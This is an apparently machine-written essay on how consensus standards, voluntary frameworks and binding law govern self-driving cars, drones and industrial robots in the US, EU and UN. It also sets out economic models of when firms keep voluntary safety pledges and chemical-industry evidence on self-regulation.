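# Voluntary Coordination and Binding Rules for Self-Driving Cars, Drones and Industrial Robots

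## How standards, voluntary frameworks and law govern the three technologies

Self-driving cars, drones and industrial robots are machines that control some or all of their own movement in places where people drive, walk or work. A self-driving car has an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within set limits. SAE International, an engineering society, classes these systems as Levels 3 to 5. The far more common Level 2 systems steer and brake, but they only assist a human driver, who must supervise them. Drones are aircraft with no pilot on board. Some follow a route on their own, and many are controlled remotely. Industrial robots are programmable machines, mostly jointed arms, that weld, lift and assemble. Factories have used them since the 1960s, while small commercial drones spread in the 2010s and driverless taxis in the 2020s.

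Governments and companies have managed the dangers of self-driving cars, drones and industrial robots with technical standards, guidance, pledges and law, in a mix that differs by country and by machine. Some officials prefer a coordination-first approach, in which they rely on standards and voluntary frameworks first and legislate later, if at all. In an earlier policy statement on automated vehicles, the U.S. Department of Transportation promised to support voluntary, consensus-based standards whenever possible because they can adapt as the technology changes. But the Center for Auto Safety (2026), a US consumer group, told Congress that historically, when no regulation required life-saving equipment in cars, buyers could typically get it only by paying extra.

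### Three instruments on one scale

A consensus standard is a technical document that a committee of interested parties, mostly from industry, agrees on. It binds no one until a law, contract or regulator refers to it. A voluntary framework is guidance or a pledge, from government or industry, that firms can decline to follow without legal penalty. A binding rule is a legal duty enforced by a sanction, such as a fine, a recall, or the refusal or loss of permission to operate.

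In practice these shade into one another. Five arrangements mark the way from least legal force to most:

1. Private standard. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, creates no legal duty by itself. A factory owner may buy a copy and ignore it.
2. Public guidance. In 2017 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, listed 12 safety elements for ADS developers and invited them to publish a Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment. A developer that published nothing faced no penalty.
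3. Standard as a means of compliance. US law requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position in flight, a duty called Remote ID. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts a standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, as one way to meet it.
4. Self-certification to a binding rule. A carmaker in the United States itself declares that its brakes meet the federal brake standard, and NHTSA checks afterwards.
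5. Approval before sale. In the European Union an authority must approve a car's design before anyone may sell it, a system called type approval.

The scale measures only legal force. A private standard can require much more engineering than a binding rule, and a binding rule can address the wrong problem. US car law is a good example.

### Cars

NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against them. By statute each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The existing standards cover brakes, lamps, wipers, seat belts and much else, but none yet tests how an ADS drives.

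NHTSA can also force a recall when a driverless car has a safety defect, even if the car meets every FMVSS. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. States control licensing, registration and traffic law, and some require permits for driverless operation.

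NHTSA's current programme, the AV Framework, dates from April 2025. Much of the work described in *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (NHTSA, 2026) removes requirements that assume a human driver. For example, NHTSA has proposed exempting vehicles without manual controls from the standards on wipers and windscreen defrosting. It has also trimmed its 2021 Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report certain crashes, and opened a research exemption to US-built vehicles. Some of the changes add equipment. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) reports an October proposal for cyan lights on automated vehicles.

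A company whose design does not meet a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) needs an exemption before it can sell or commercially deploy the vehicle. NHTSA used to set any conditions once, for the vehicle's whole life. It now issues an operational authorisation based on what the automated driving system (ADS) can do at the time, and can widen or tighten it later. Zoox, which builds a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, received an exemption on these terms in July 2026. It covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The programme's stated aim is to clear barriers, but this exemption process is the closest US car regulation comes to approval before sale.

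The larger change is still only planned. On 10 March 2026 NHTSA announced a rulemaking on ADS performance that it expects to end in one or more new FMVSS. According to the federal regulatory agenda, which the Office of Management and Budget publishes, NHTSA would identify "behavioral competencies" (things an ADS must be able to do on the road), devise objective and repeatable tests for them, and choose metrics to track safety outcomes. The agency acknowledges in the agenda entry that no uniform way of assessing ADS safety exists today. The agenda scheduled an advance notice, which asks the public questions before any rule text exists, for October 2026. A proposal and a final rule would have to follow. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish within President Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. The agenda lists the rulemaking as deregulatory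 even though it would create new standards, apparently because one national standard would displace differing state laws.

#### The United Nations rules of June 2026

Other countries have moved first, through the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle rules. On 24 June 2026 it adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems. It voted on two regulations with matching content, one under each of two treaties. The UN Regulation, to which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives the number 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement based on type approval. The global technical regulation belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes self-certifying countries such as the United States.

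Sources disagree on the starting date. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put it roughly a month after the vote, while the secretary of the responsible working party told AFP (via CTV News) that he expected January 2027. The later date fits the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object to a new regulation.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, explains what the draft text requires. The manufacturer must run a safety management system, meaning company processes for finding and controlling hazards from development to use on the road, and must submit it to periodic internal and external audits. It must define the conditions in which the automated driving system may operate, including road types, speeds, weather and light. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system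 poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and authorities may question whether the simulation is credible or call for more tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-relevant events and update its account of the hazards based on what it learns. An on-board recorder stores the data.

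The draft UN rules set no quantitative thresholds. They require, for instance, that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision", and UN News reports a benchmark of a competent human driver. The lack of thresholds is the main obstacle to using the rules in American law. The United States voted for the text, but each party to the 1998 agreement decides through its own procedures what to adopt, and Sidley judged that the country almost certainly would not copy the text into its regulations. Morrison wants standards under which a manufacturer "can know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. A safety case cannot give that certainty, since two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the argument holds, but it can deal with situations that test writers did not foresee, which are common in driving. China seems to want some of both approaches. Its delegate described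 a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

#### The SELF DRIVE Act

A draft bill in the US Congress would bring the safety case into American law without type approval. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, released the draft SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026, the third bill of that name since 2017. According to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would require NHTSA to issue an FMVSS by 30 September 2027. Under that standard, manufacturers would have to complete a safety case for each version of an ADS and hand it over on request, but they would not need to have it approved first.

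The draft also includes preemption, under which federal law displaces state law. A state could not ban the sale of an ADS vehicle whose manufacturer had developed a safety case, though it might keep powers over vehicles already in use, such as revoking an operating licence. Sidley saw a problem in the draft's use of terms such as "appropriately" and "sufficient" to describe the competencies a safety case must demonstrate, because the statute requires objective standards. If NHTSA found a safety case inadequate and the manufacturer disagreed, the law would provide little basis for resolving the dispute.

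The bill's supporters split over preemption. An industry group that represents Waymo and others pushed for the measure against union resistance, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). The Center for Auto Safety called the bill's claim of federal authority broad and unnecessary. On 10 February, a House subcommittee voted 12 to 11 to send the bill to the full committee. Dingell, who had by then withdrawn her sponsorship, voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive. In June, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reported that the full committee had still not reached bipartisan agreement.

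Automated trucks fared better in the BUILD America 250 Act, a large transport funding bill that cleared a different House committee by 62 to 2 in May. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that an automated truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill had not become law by 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the committee's likely next chair, Rick Larsen, did not intend to start from scratch. Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when the new Congress sits in early January 2027, so supporters of either measure would then have to reintroduce it.

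### Drones

Aviation law, unlike car law, normally requires the government to approve an aircraft's design before it flies. Drone rules are largely exceptions to that requirement. In the United States, the FAA's Part 107 lets a certified remote pilot fly a drone under 55 pounds for work without an airworthiness certificate, generally below 400 feet and within sight. Binding law therefore regulates how most small drones are flown more than how they are designed.

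Where the FAA does regulate drone design, it tends to set the requirement and leave the technical details to a standards committee. The clearest example is Remote ID, where the regulation lists what the drone must broadcast. The ASTM standard, which the FAA accepted with some additions in 2022, specifies message formats, transmission methods and tests. A manufacturer then files a declaration that its product follows an accepted method. It may propose a different method, but the FAA must accept it first. In August 2025 the FAA proposed extending this approach to drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Their manufacturers would declare compliance with accepted consensus standards instead of obtaining a conventional airworthiness certificate.

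The European Union divides the work in a similar way, with more checking before sale. One regulation covers operations and sorts flights by risk. Low-risk flights need no authorisation, riskier ones usually need it, and the riskiest require certification much like that of crewed aircraft. A companion regulation covers the product. It defines drone classes C0 to C6, with limits on properties such as mass and speed, and the manufacturer marks each drone with its class. European standards bodies write the test methods. For some classes, the manufacturer may assess its own product if it has followed the relevant harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission has formally recognised for this purpose. For other classes, an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, must be involved.

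### Industrial robots

The United States has no federal safety regulation specifically for industrial robots, according to *Robotics*, a guidance page of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The page lists general rules that apply to robots and other machines, including those on machine guarding and on cutting the power before maintenance. It also lists consensus standards, which are not OSHA regulations. The main one is R15.06, whose 2012 edition is the US adoption of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. Both standards have newer editions.

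R15.06 nevertheless has some legal force through the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. For a citation to stand, OSHA must show that the hazard was recognised and that the employer had a feasible way to reduce it. A published standard helps to prove both. Ignoring R15.06 is therefore useful evidence against an employer, though it is not itself a violation. The duty falls on employers, so it reaches robot makers only indirectly, through what their customers demand. OSHA must also argue each case on its facts, often after someone has been hurt.

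European machinery law places the safety duty on whoever puts the machine on the market. The Machinery Directive, which a new Machinery Regulation replaces in January 2027, sets essential safety requirements in general terms. The manufacturer assesses the machine, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. If the machine follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A robot arm sold without a tool or a specific task counts as partly completed machinery, so the firm that installs it in a working cell usually carries the final responsibility. Following a harmonised standard is the ordinary route to lawful sale in Europe, while much the same document serves as evidence in a dispute in America.

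### Why "voluntary or binding" is often a false choice

The ASTM standard for Remote ID and the robot standard R15.06 are voluntary texts that gain force through separate laws. Regulators also depend on voluntary work, because they need someone to develop the objective tests they want to use. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium, run by an affiliate of SAE International, to gather data for its binding ADS performance standard. Meanwhile, it is rewriting its 2017 guidance and continuing to investigate defects and oversee recalls. The U.S. Department of Transportation's wider strategy, *America Leads* (2026), published in September, creates no binding obligations. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) still advises companies to study it as a forecast of future rules and enforcement.

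Regulators can also back guidance with the threat of enforcement. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what it called "a clear pattern" of interference with police, ambulances and firefighters. Fischer (2026), in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, points out that the letter set no performance standard and named no company, though it reminded developers of the agency's enforcement powers. Later that month, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to turn the agency's voluntary request into law. The bill would require a hotline that answers within 30 seconds and compliance within two minutes with orders to avoid an area, with civil penalties for failure. It would also require emergency guides that follow a private international consensus standard.

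Some voluntary frameworks are truly optional. NHTSA invited self-assessments from companies in 2017, and a company could decline without legal consequences. But the label "voluntary" does not reliably show whether a firm is free to decline. It is more useful to ask who wrote the technical content, who checks it and when, and what the consequences of a breach are.

### What would count as success

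An instrument succeeds if it leads to fewer injuries per unit of exposure than would have occurred without it. Exposure means miles driven, hours flown or hours of robot operation. Raw counts can mislead because they leave out exposure. If a factory's robot injuries fall from ten a year to eight while robot hours fall by half, the injury rate has risen by 60 per cent. Similarly, the 517 ADS crashes reported to NHTSA between mid-June and the end of 2025 cannot be turned into a rate without the number of miles driven. The draft SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to report those miles every quarter for at least five years.

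The comparison with what "would have occurred without it" is difficult because nobody can observe that outcome. Technology improves by itself, and the firms that sign pledges may already be the careful ones. The comparison also has to include whatever people would use instead. A strict rule could lower the injury rate of driverless cars and still do harm if it kept a safer machine off the road and left more trips to human drivers. Supporters of putting coordination first rely heavily on this possibility, which depends on the machine actually being safer, and someone must measure that.

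Compliance is easier to count than safety, but a compliance figure is evidence of safety only when there is separate reason to think that the required act prevents injuries. A robotaxi without wipers can breach a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) even if its sensors do not need a clear windscreen. Driving into the scene of a fire breaches no FMVSS, so full compliance with the current standards would not solve the problem raised in NHTSA's July letter.

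### The regimes side by side

| Sector | Instrument | Who writes it | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | FMVSS and defect law | Congress and NHTSA | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA checks afterwards | Recall, civil penalty |
| Cars, US | 2017 ADS guidance | NHTSA | No one | No penalty |
| Cars, type-approval countries | UN Regulation on ADS | Governments in the UN forum | Approval authority before sale; monitoring in service | Refusal or loss of approval |
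| Drones, US | Remote ID rule with ASTM standard | FAA; ASTM committee | Manufacturer declares; FAA reviews | Loss of accepted status, civil penalty |
| Drones, EU | Product and operating regulations with European standards | EU institutions; standards bodies | Manufacturer or notified body; national authorities | Removal from market, national penalties |
| Robots, US | General duty clause, with R15.06 as evidence | Congress; industry committee | Employer; OSHA inspectors | Citation and fine under the clause, none under R15.06 itself |
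| Robots, EU | Machinery law with ISO 10218 | EU institutions; standards bodies | Manufacturer or installer; notified body for some machines | Removal from market, national penalties |

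## Theory: when firms have reason to keep a voluntary safety agreement

Most of the regimes described so far leave firms some room to decline, to comply only on paper or to do as little as they can. Economists study that choice by asking what a firm gains from keeping an agreement and what it gains from breaking it, given what its rivals do. The answer differs between two situations that are both called coordination. In a matching problem, firms do better when they all do the same thing, so each has reason to keep an agreement that the others keep. In a contribution problem, each firm does best when the others pay for safety and it does not.

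### Matching and contributing

Remote ID involves both problems. Suppose two drone makers must each choose a radio format for the broadcast, and receivers and software cost less if both choose the same one. The table shows each firm's hypothetical yearly gain in millions of dollars, with Firm 1's listed first.

| | Firm 2 uses format A | Firm 2 uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 uses format A | 10, 10 | 2, 2 |
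| Firm 1 uses format B | 2, 2 | 8, 8 |

If Firm 1 expects Firm 2 to use format A, it uses A as well, and neither has any reason to cheat afterwards, so they need no inspector. But they can also get stuck with format B. Each would earn $2 million more if both used A, but a firm that switched alone would drop from $8 million to $2 million. Prakash, in *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, calls technical standards that lower everyone's costs "market promoting", and these are the easy case for voluntary action.

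Getting drones to broadcast at all is a contribution problem, because the maker pays for the transmitter while much of the benefit goes to police, airports and other aircraft. US law requires the broadcast and leaves message formats to a standards committee. This division is roughly consistent with the theory, under which contribution problems call for binding rules and the choice of a common format can be left to voluntary agreement.

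An example with invented numbers shows why a costly precaution is harder to agree on. Suppose a precaution costs a driverless-car company $10 million a year and lowers its chance of a serious accident that year by 2 percentage points. An accident would cost the company $300 million and the whole industry, including that company, $900 million, because customers and regulators would turn against every company. The precaution is worth $6 million to the company (2 per cent of $300 million) and $18 million to the industry (2 per cent of $900 million). The company would lose $4 million by taking the precaution, so it doesn't, even though the industry as a whole would gain $8 million.

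Now let the industry consist of two such companies, so that an accident at one costs the other $600 million. Measured against the outcome in which neither acts, the gains in millions of dollars are:

| | Firm 2 takes the precaution | Firm 2 skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 takes the precaution | 8, 8 | −4, 12 |
| Firm 1 skips it | 12, −4 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Firm 2 does, Firm 1 is $4 million better off skipping the precaution. The same is true for Firm 2, so both skip it and earn nothing, when they could have earned $8 million each by taking it. A promise to take the precaution doesn't change the payoffs in the table unless a firm loses something by breaking it.

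When Ford or Chrysler announced a recall, its rival General Motors lost more than the recalling firm did, according to a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman that Barnett and King cite in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*.

The $900 million also excludes losses for which injured people are never compensated. If those came to another $600 million, the precaution would be worth $30 million to society. But the industry itself would gain only $18 million, so it would refuse to pay $25 million for the precaution even if it had solved its internal problem perfectly. Self-regulation can at best bring firms to the level of safety that suits the industry.

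### How large a penalty has to be

The gap in the example is $4 million, so a penalty for skipping the precaution works if the company expects it to cost at least that much. The expected penalty is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. If inspectors catch half of all violators, a fine of $8 million is enough. The fine must be $40 million if they catch one in ten, and $400 million if they catch one in a hundred, which is more than the accident would cost the company.

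A regulator that acts only after an accident needs a much larger penalty. The precaution lowers the chance of an accident by just 2 percentage points, so the company must expect to pay an extra $200 million per accident to break even on taking it. Enforcement after the fact, such as an OSHA citation that follows an injury, is therefore weak unless the company stands to lose a very large sum or inspectors also visit workplaces where nobody has been hurt.

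Trade associations have fewer penalties they can use. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that US antitrust law stops firms from jointly boycotting a competitor, and that fines set by an association are likely to worry antitrust officials too. An association can still expel violators, but this is no threat to a firm if membership is worth little to it. If membership is worth $20 million a year and the association catches and expels one violator in four, the expected loss is $5 million and our company takes the precaution.

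### The threat of a law

Before a law exists, a government cannot impose fines, but it can make a law look likely. Most of the theory on this comes from pollution policy, where governments have signed hundreds of voluntary agreements with industry since the early 1990s.

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator that offers a firm a voluntary target while a legislature might pass a law. The firm accepts the target if meeting it costs less than the expected cost of the law. Suppose the law would cost the firm $20 million and has an even chance of passing. The firm will then accept a voluntary standard that costs up to $10 million. If the chance falls to one in five, it will accept nothing above $4 million. Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, there is always some agreement that both sides prefer, however small the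 threat. Because a weaker threat leads to a weaker standard, the existence of an agreement is poor evidence that its standard is strict.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) added lobbying to the model as the source of the threat of a law. In models of this kind, campaigners must spend time and money to get a law passed, and the industry does just enough voluntarily to make the campaign not worth the trouble.

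*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) presents a model in which a more likely law can either raise or lower voluntary action. Putting an invented campaign cost of 0.02 into its formulas illustrates this. If a bill has a 5 per cent chance of passing, the industry does a fifth of what the law would require, which is enough to deter campaigners from pushing for the bill. At 50 per cent, the industry does nothing, because deterring the campaign would take 92 per cent of the law's requirement and risking the vote is cheaper. At 95 per cent, deterring the campaign is cheaper than risking the vote, so the industry does nearly everything the law would have required.

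These models assume that a firm keeps the bargain it makes. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, dropped that assumption, since almost no such agreement is legally binding. The regulator's only sanction is to ask for the law later. A firm then keeps its pledge only if

C(B) ≤ δ [C(L) + x(L)]

where C(B) is the cost of the pledge, C(L) the cost of the law, x(L) what the firm would spend on lobbying to soften that law, and δ a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the firm cares less about the future. If the law would cost $20 million and the lobbying $2 million, a patient firm with δ = 0.9 keeps any pledge that costs up to $19.8 million. An impatient one with δ = 0.4 stops at $8.8 million. It may still sign something more expensive, with no intention of complying, because signing postpones the law.

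Glachant concludes that if regulators could enforce pledges perfectly, a pledge would always beat the law, because the firm would accept a stricter target to avoid the cost of lobbying. With realistic enforcement, neither is always better, and pledges do better in two different settings. In the first, the legislature resists lobbying and the firm is patient, so the threatened law is strict and the firm takes it seriously. In the second, lobbying easily sways the legislature and the firm is impatient. The pledge is then unreliable, but lobbying would have weakened the law so much that the pledge may still be the better of two poor options.

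Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studied programmes in which a government offers firms modest technical help and good publicity for reaching a goal. He argued that these programmes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible. If so, a voluntary programme can look weak partly because political opposition had already ruled out anything stronger, and a simple comparison with sectors that have binding rules would be unfair.

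### Free riders

A threat against a whole industry invites free riding. If enough other firms meet the target, the law never comes, and a firm that did nothing escapes it too. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms that emit 10 units of pollution each. The regulator wants the total down from 20 to 16 and will tax emissions at $4 a unit if the firms fail. Their profits are:

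| | Firm 2 participates | Firm 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 participates | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 does not participate | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

Unlike in the precaution example, refusing is not always a firm's best choice. If Firm 2 stays out, Firm 1 earns 84 by making the whole cut alone and 64 by refusing, so it makes the cut. If Firm 2 joins, Firm 1 earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so it stays out. One firm therefore cuts its emissions by four units, the other cuts none, and the industry meets its target. This outcome is inefficient because the firms' combined profits before tax are 184, compared with 192 if the tax had made each firm cut two units.

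A stricter target makes the agreement fragile. When Dawson and Segerson lower the cap to 12 units, a lone participant earns 36, the same as it would under the tax. It is then also stable for both firms to refuse, so the agreement may fail.

Partial participation, which was enough for the polluters in Dawson and Segerson's model, is probably less useful among makers of dangerous machines. A regulator concerned with total emissions can accept cuts from any firm, so some firms can make up for others that do nothing. But a careful robotaxi company cannot offset a rival's fatal crash by making its own cars safer, and one such crash may prompt legislation.

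Some firms take part in a voluntary programme even when others free-ride on it. Lenox expects these to be large companies with most of their business in the industry, since they have the most to lose if the programme collapses. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* found evidence in ten years of chemical industry data that firms took part to sustain a generally useful institution, even though free riders also benefited.

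### Who joins, and what they do afterwards

Membership of a safety programme is also a signal that can reassure customers and, in a lawsuit, serve as evidence that a company took reasonable care. A company with a poor safety record may value that signal more than a company with a good one, which leads to adverse selection, where the programme disproportionately attracts companies with poor records.

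Suppose a safety badge costs $2 million a year in fees and is worth $5 million to a company with a bad record, but only $1 million to a company that customers already trust. Only the company with the bad record joins. If an outside audit then forces members to do $10 million of safety work, that company must either do the work or leave. The badge starts to indicate that a company is safe, so it becomes more valuable to the trusted company.

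After joining, firms may also make less effort, because membership protects them either way. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenox reports both problems in Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's programme, which in its first decade let members monitor themselves and expelled nobody. He adds that some clean firms may stay out of such a programme because its members have a bad name. Comparing members with non-members therefore confuses the programme's effect with differences between the firms that chose to join and those that didn't.

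The remedy is a credible check. Prakash ranks audits from least to most likely to be trusted by outsiders: those done by the firm itself, by its industry association, by an external auditor the firm pays, and by an external auditor it does not pay. More successful programmes often use third parties, according to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. NHTSA's Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment falls into the first category, the one outsiders are least likely to trust.

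### Shared reputation

The $900 million in the worked example is based on the assumption that people who read about one company's crash will think worse of the others. Barnett and King call this shared reputation a kind of commons, comparable to a fishery that any one boat can ruin. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to police one another. Its founding chairman explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee".

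A shared reputation gives an industry a strong motive to organise around safety, since every firm suffers from the worst performer, but it also weakens each firm's private motive to be careful, because most of the damage from its own carelessness falls on competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes this argument about AI developers, among whom one careless company could devastate the industry while strong competition rewards cutting corners. The paper suggests compulsory insurance, with the insurer policing the industry.

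A government can also help the public tell firms apart. Lenox's example is the Toxics Release Inventory, a public US database of factory emissions. If customers and campaigners know which company pollutes heavily, they can punish that company alone, so each firm has its own reason to improve. NHTSA's crash-reporting order could do something similar for driverless cars, provided the public also gets the mileage data needed to compare companies fairly.

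In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI companies (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026), a shared danger can be enough to restrain both without government involvement. Each company chooses how fast to develop its technology, while safety advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading company gets ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader holds back until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. The contribution problem then resembles the choice between radio formats, because each company will hold back if it expects the other to. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because it can build a lead before its rival responds.

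Driverless cars, drones and factory robots are probably at the low end of that scale. A bad crash can seriously damage an operator's business and hurt its rivals, but it is unlikely to shut down the whole industry permanently.

### Whether to wait before legislating

The case for trying voluntary coordination before binding rules is that firms know their machines better than officials do, so a rule written now might demand the wrong thing. Prakash notes a widespread view that governments are slow to understand complex technology. But officials' lack of knowledge also weakens voluntary agreements, because a regulator who cannot judge a technology cannot judge whether a pledge about it is demanding. That lack of knowledge is a better reason to make firms report what they know, as the Standing General Order did years before any performance standard, than to leave them alone.

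Rules also become outdated, as the federal wiper standard did once cars could drive themselves. Voluntary programmes let firms choose and change their own methods. Binding law can allow some of that flexibility too. Under Remote ID, for example, an engineering change does not have to wait for a new regulation.

The most serious worry is that an early rule locks in a bad design or suppresses experiments that would have succeeded. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a prize, where skipping precautions is cheaper and faster but risks disaster. If skipping makes a team one and a half times as fast, teams choose safety unprompted when the disaster risk is above about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they skip precautions although they would do better as a group by taking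 them. Below 33 per cent, skipping is better for the group, and a blanket penalty does harm. Early on, nobody knows which range a technology falls in. Han and colleagues cite David Collingridge's double bind, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict before it spreads and the technology is hard to control afterwards.

The 33 per cent figure should not guide policy on cars, because the model counts only the risk-taker's own lost winnings as the loss from a disaster and leaves out harm to bystanders. Including that harm shrinks the zone in which skipping precautions is good for society, possibly to nothing. The double bind is also as much a reason to act early as to wait, because fleets, factories and habits become entrenched during a voluntary period too.

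The proposed solution is more useful than the thresholds. Teams that decline to pledge face no penalty, but a team that pledges and then cheats is punished by its partner or an outside body. In the middle zone, this produced more safety than punishment alone. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, by contrast, remained optional even for companies that had agreed to follow it.

Early rules can also slow the adoption of machines that would have saved lives. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) modelled a supplier of language models that sells to competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents. Competition pushed the firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the supplier might invest too little because it did not collect the full benefit. A minimum safety rule raised investment, but a strict one cut profits and could delay adoption or drive the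 supplier out. US robot makers are in a similar position to Tsoy's supplier, because the general duty clause binds their customers. Hansen showed that some voluntary agreements can raise firms' costs and leave society worse off, so they are not necessarily cheaper than rules.

A last hypothetical example compares legislating now with waiting. Suppose a rule written today has a 40 per cent chance of imposing a design that will cost $50 million to undo, and two more years of experience would remove that risk. Waiting would then save an expected $20 million. But if even the flawed rule would prevent $12 million of accident losses a year, waiting would cost $24 million, so legislating now is slightly better. Waiting would be better if accidents were rare enough or the likely mistake expensive enough. Its benefit also depends on firms reporting what they learn to the regulator, which otherwise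 will be no better placed to write the rule after two years.

### Predictions

The theory can be wrong about real firms, and the following predictions are specific enough for evidence to contradict them.

1. Firms will adopt compatibility standards almost universally without any penalty, and expensive precautions only patchily.
2. Firms will mostly keep a costly pledge when a credible law stands behind it and someone publishes results company by company. If the prospect of a law recedes, a firm will weaken or withdraw a safeguard that costs it money, especially one its rivals never had.
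3. Where the threat is weak, a pledge will ask for little more than firms were going to do anyway. High compliance would not refute this. A clear break from the earlier trend, or from the record of similar firms that did not sign, would.
4. In programmes without outside checks or expulsion, members will be no safer than non-members and may be worse. Adding checks and expulsion should reverse that.
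5. Voluntary effort will jump after a notorious accident, including at companies that had nothing to do with it, and the jump will be smaller where the public can tell the companies apart.

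## Experiments and statistical studies of self-regulation and enforcement

No one has randomly assigned makers of robotaxis, drones or industrial robots to voluntary or binding rules and compared the injuries that followed. The best causal evidence comes from older industries. The US chemical industry is especially useful because it has thousands of plants, public records of pollution and accidents, and a voluntary safety code that only some firms adopted. Researchers have also run experiments on enforcement in American workplaces and Indian factories.

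### Responsible Care and pollution

The US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created the Responsible Care code in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt the code and submit a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, pointed out that a firm could meet the duty to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

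King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members were mostly large firms and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each plant's reported emissions by toxicity, then compared the total with the amount expected for a plant of that size in that branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, which fits the theory of adverse selection. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. After the programme began, the yearly rate at which firms cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

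This is weak evidence that Responsible Care made its members perform worse. When King and Lenox compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms did. The programme may even have drawn campaigners' attention to non-members, in which case it helped them improve, and comparing members with them makes the programme look less effective than it was.

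Responsible Care does seem to have protected the chemical industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one firm did less harm to other firms after the programme began than in the years just before. King and Lenox warned that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution, whereas fishermen who share a fishery can only protect it by catching fewer fish.

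### Separating the programme from the firms that join it

Firms chose whether to join Responsible Care, and this self-selection can bias comparisons between members and non-members in either direction. The programme will look worse than it is if firms with stubborn pollution problems join to get help, and better if firms that were about to clean up anyway join for the publicity. Adjusting for characteristics such as size or sector accounts only for differences that researchers have measured.

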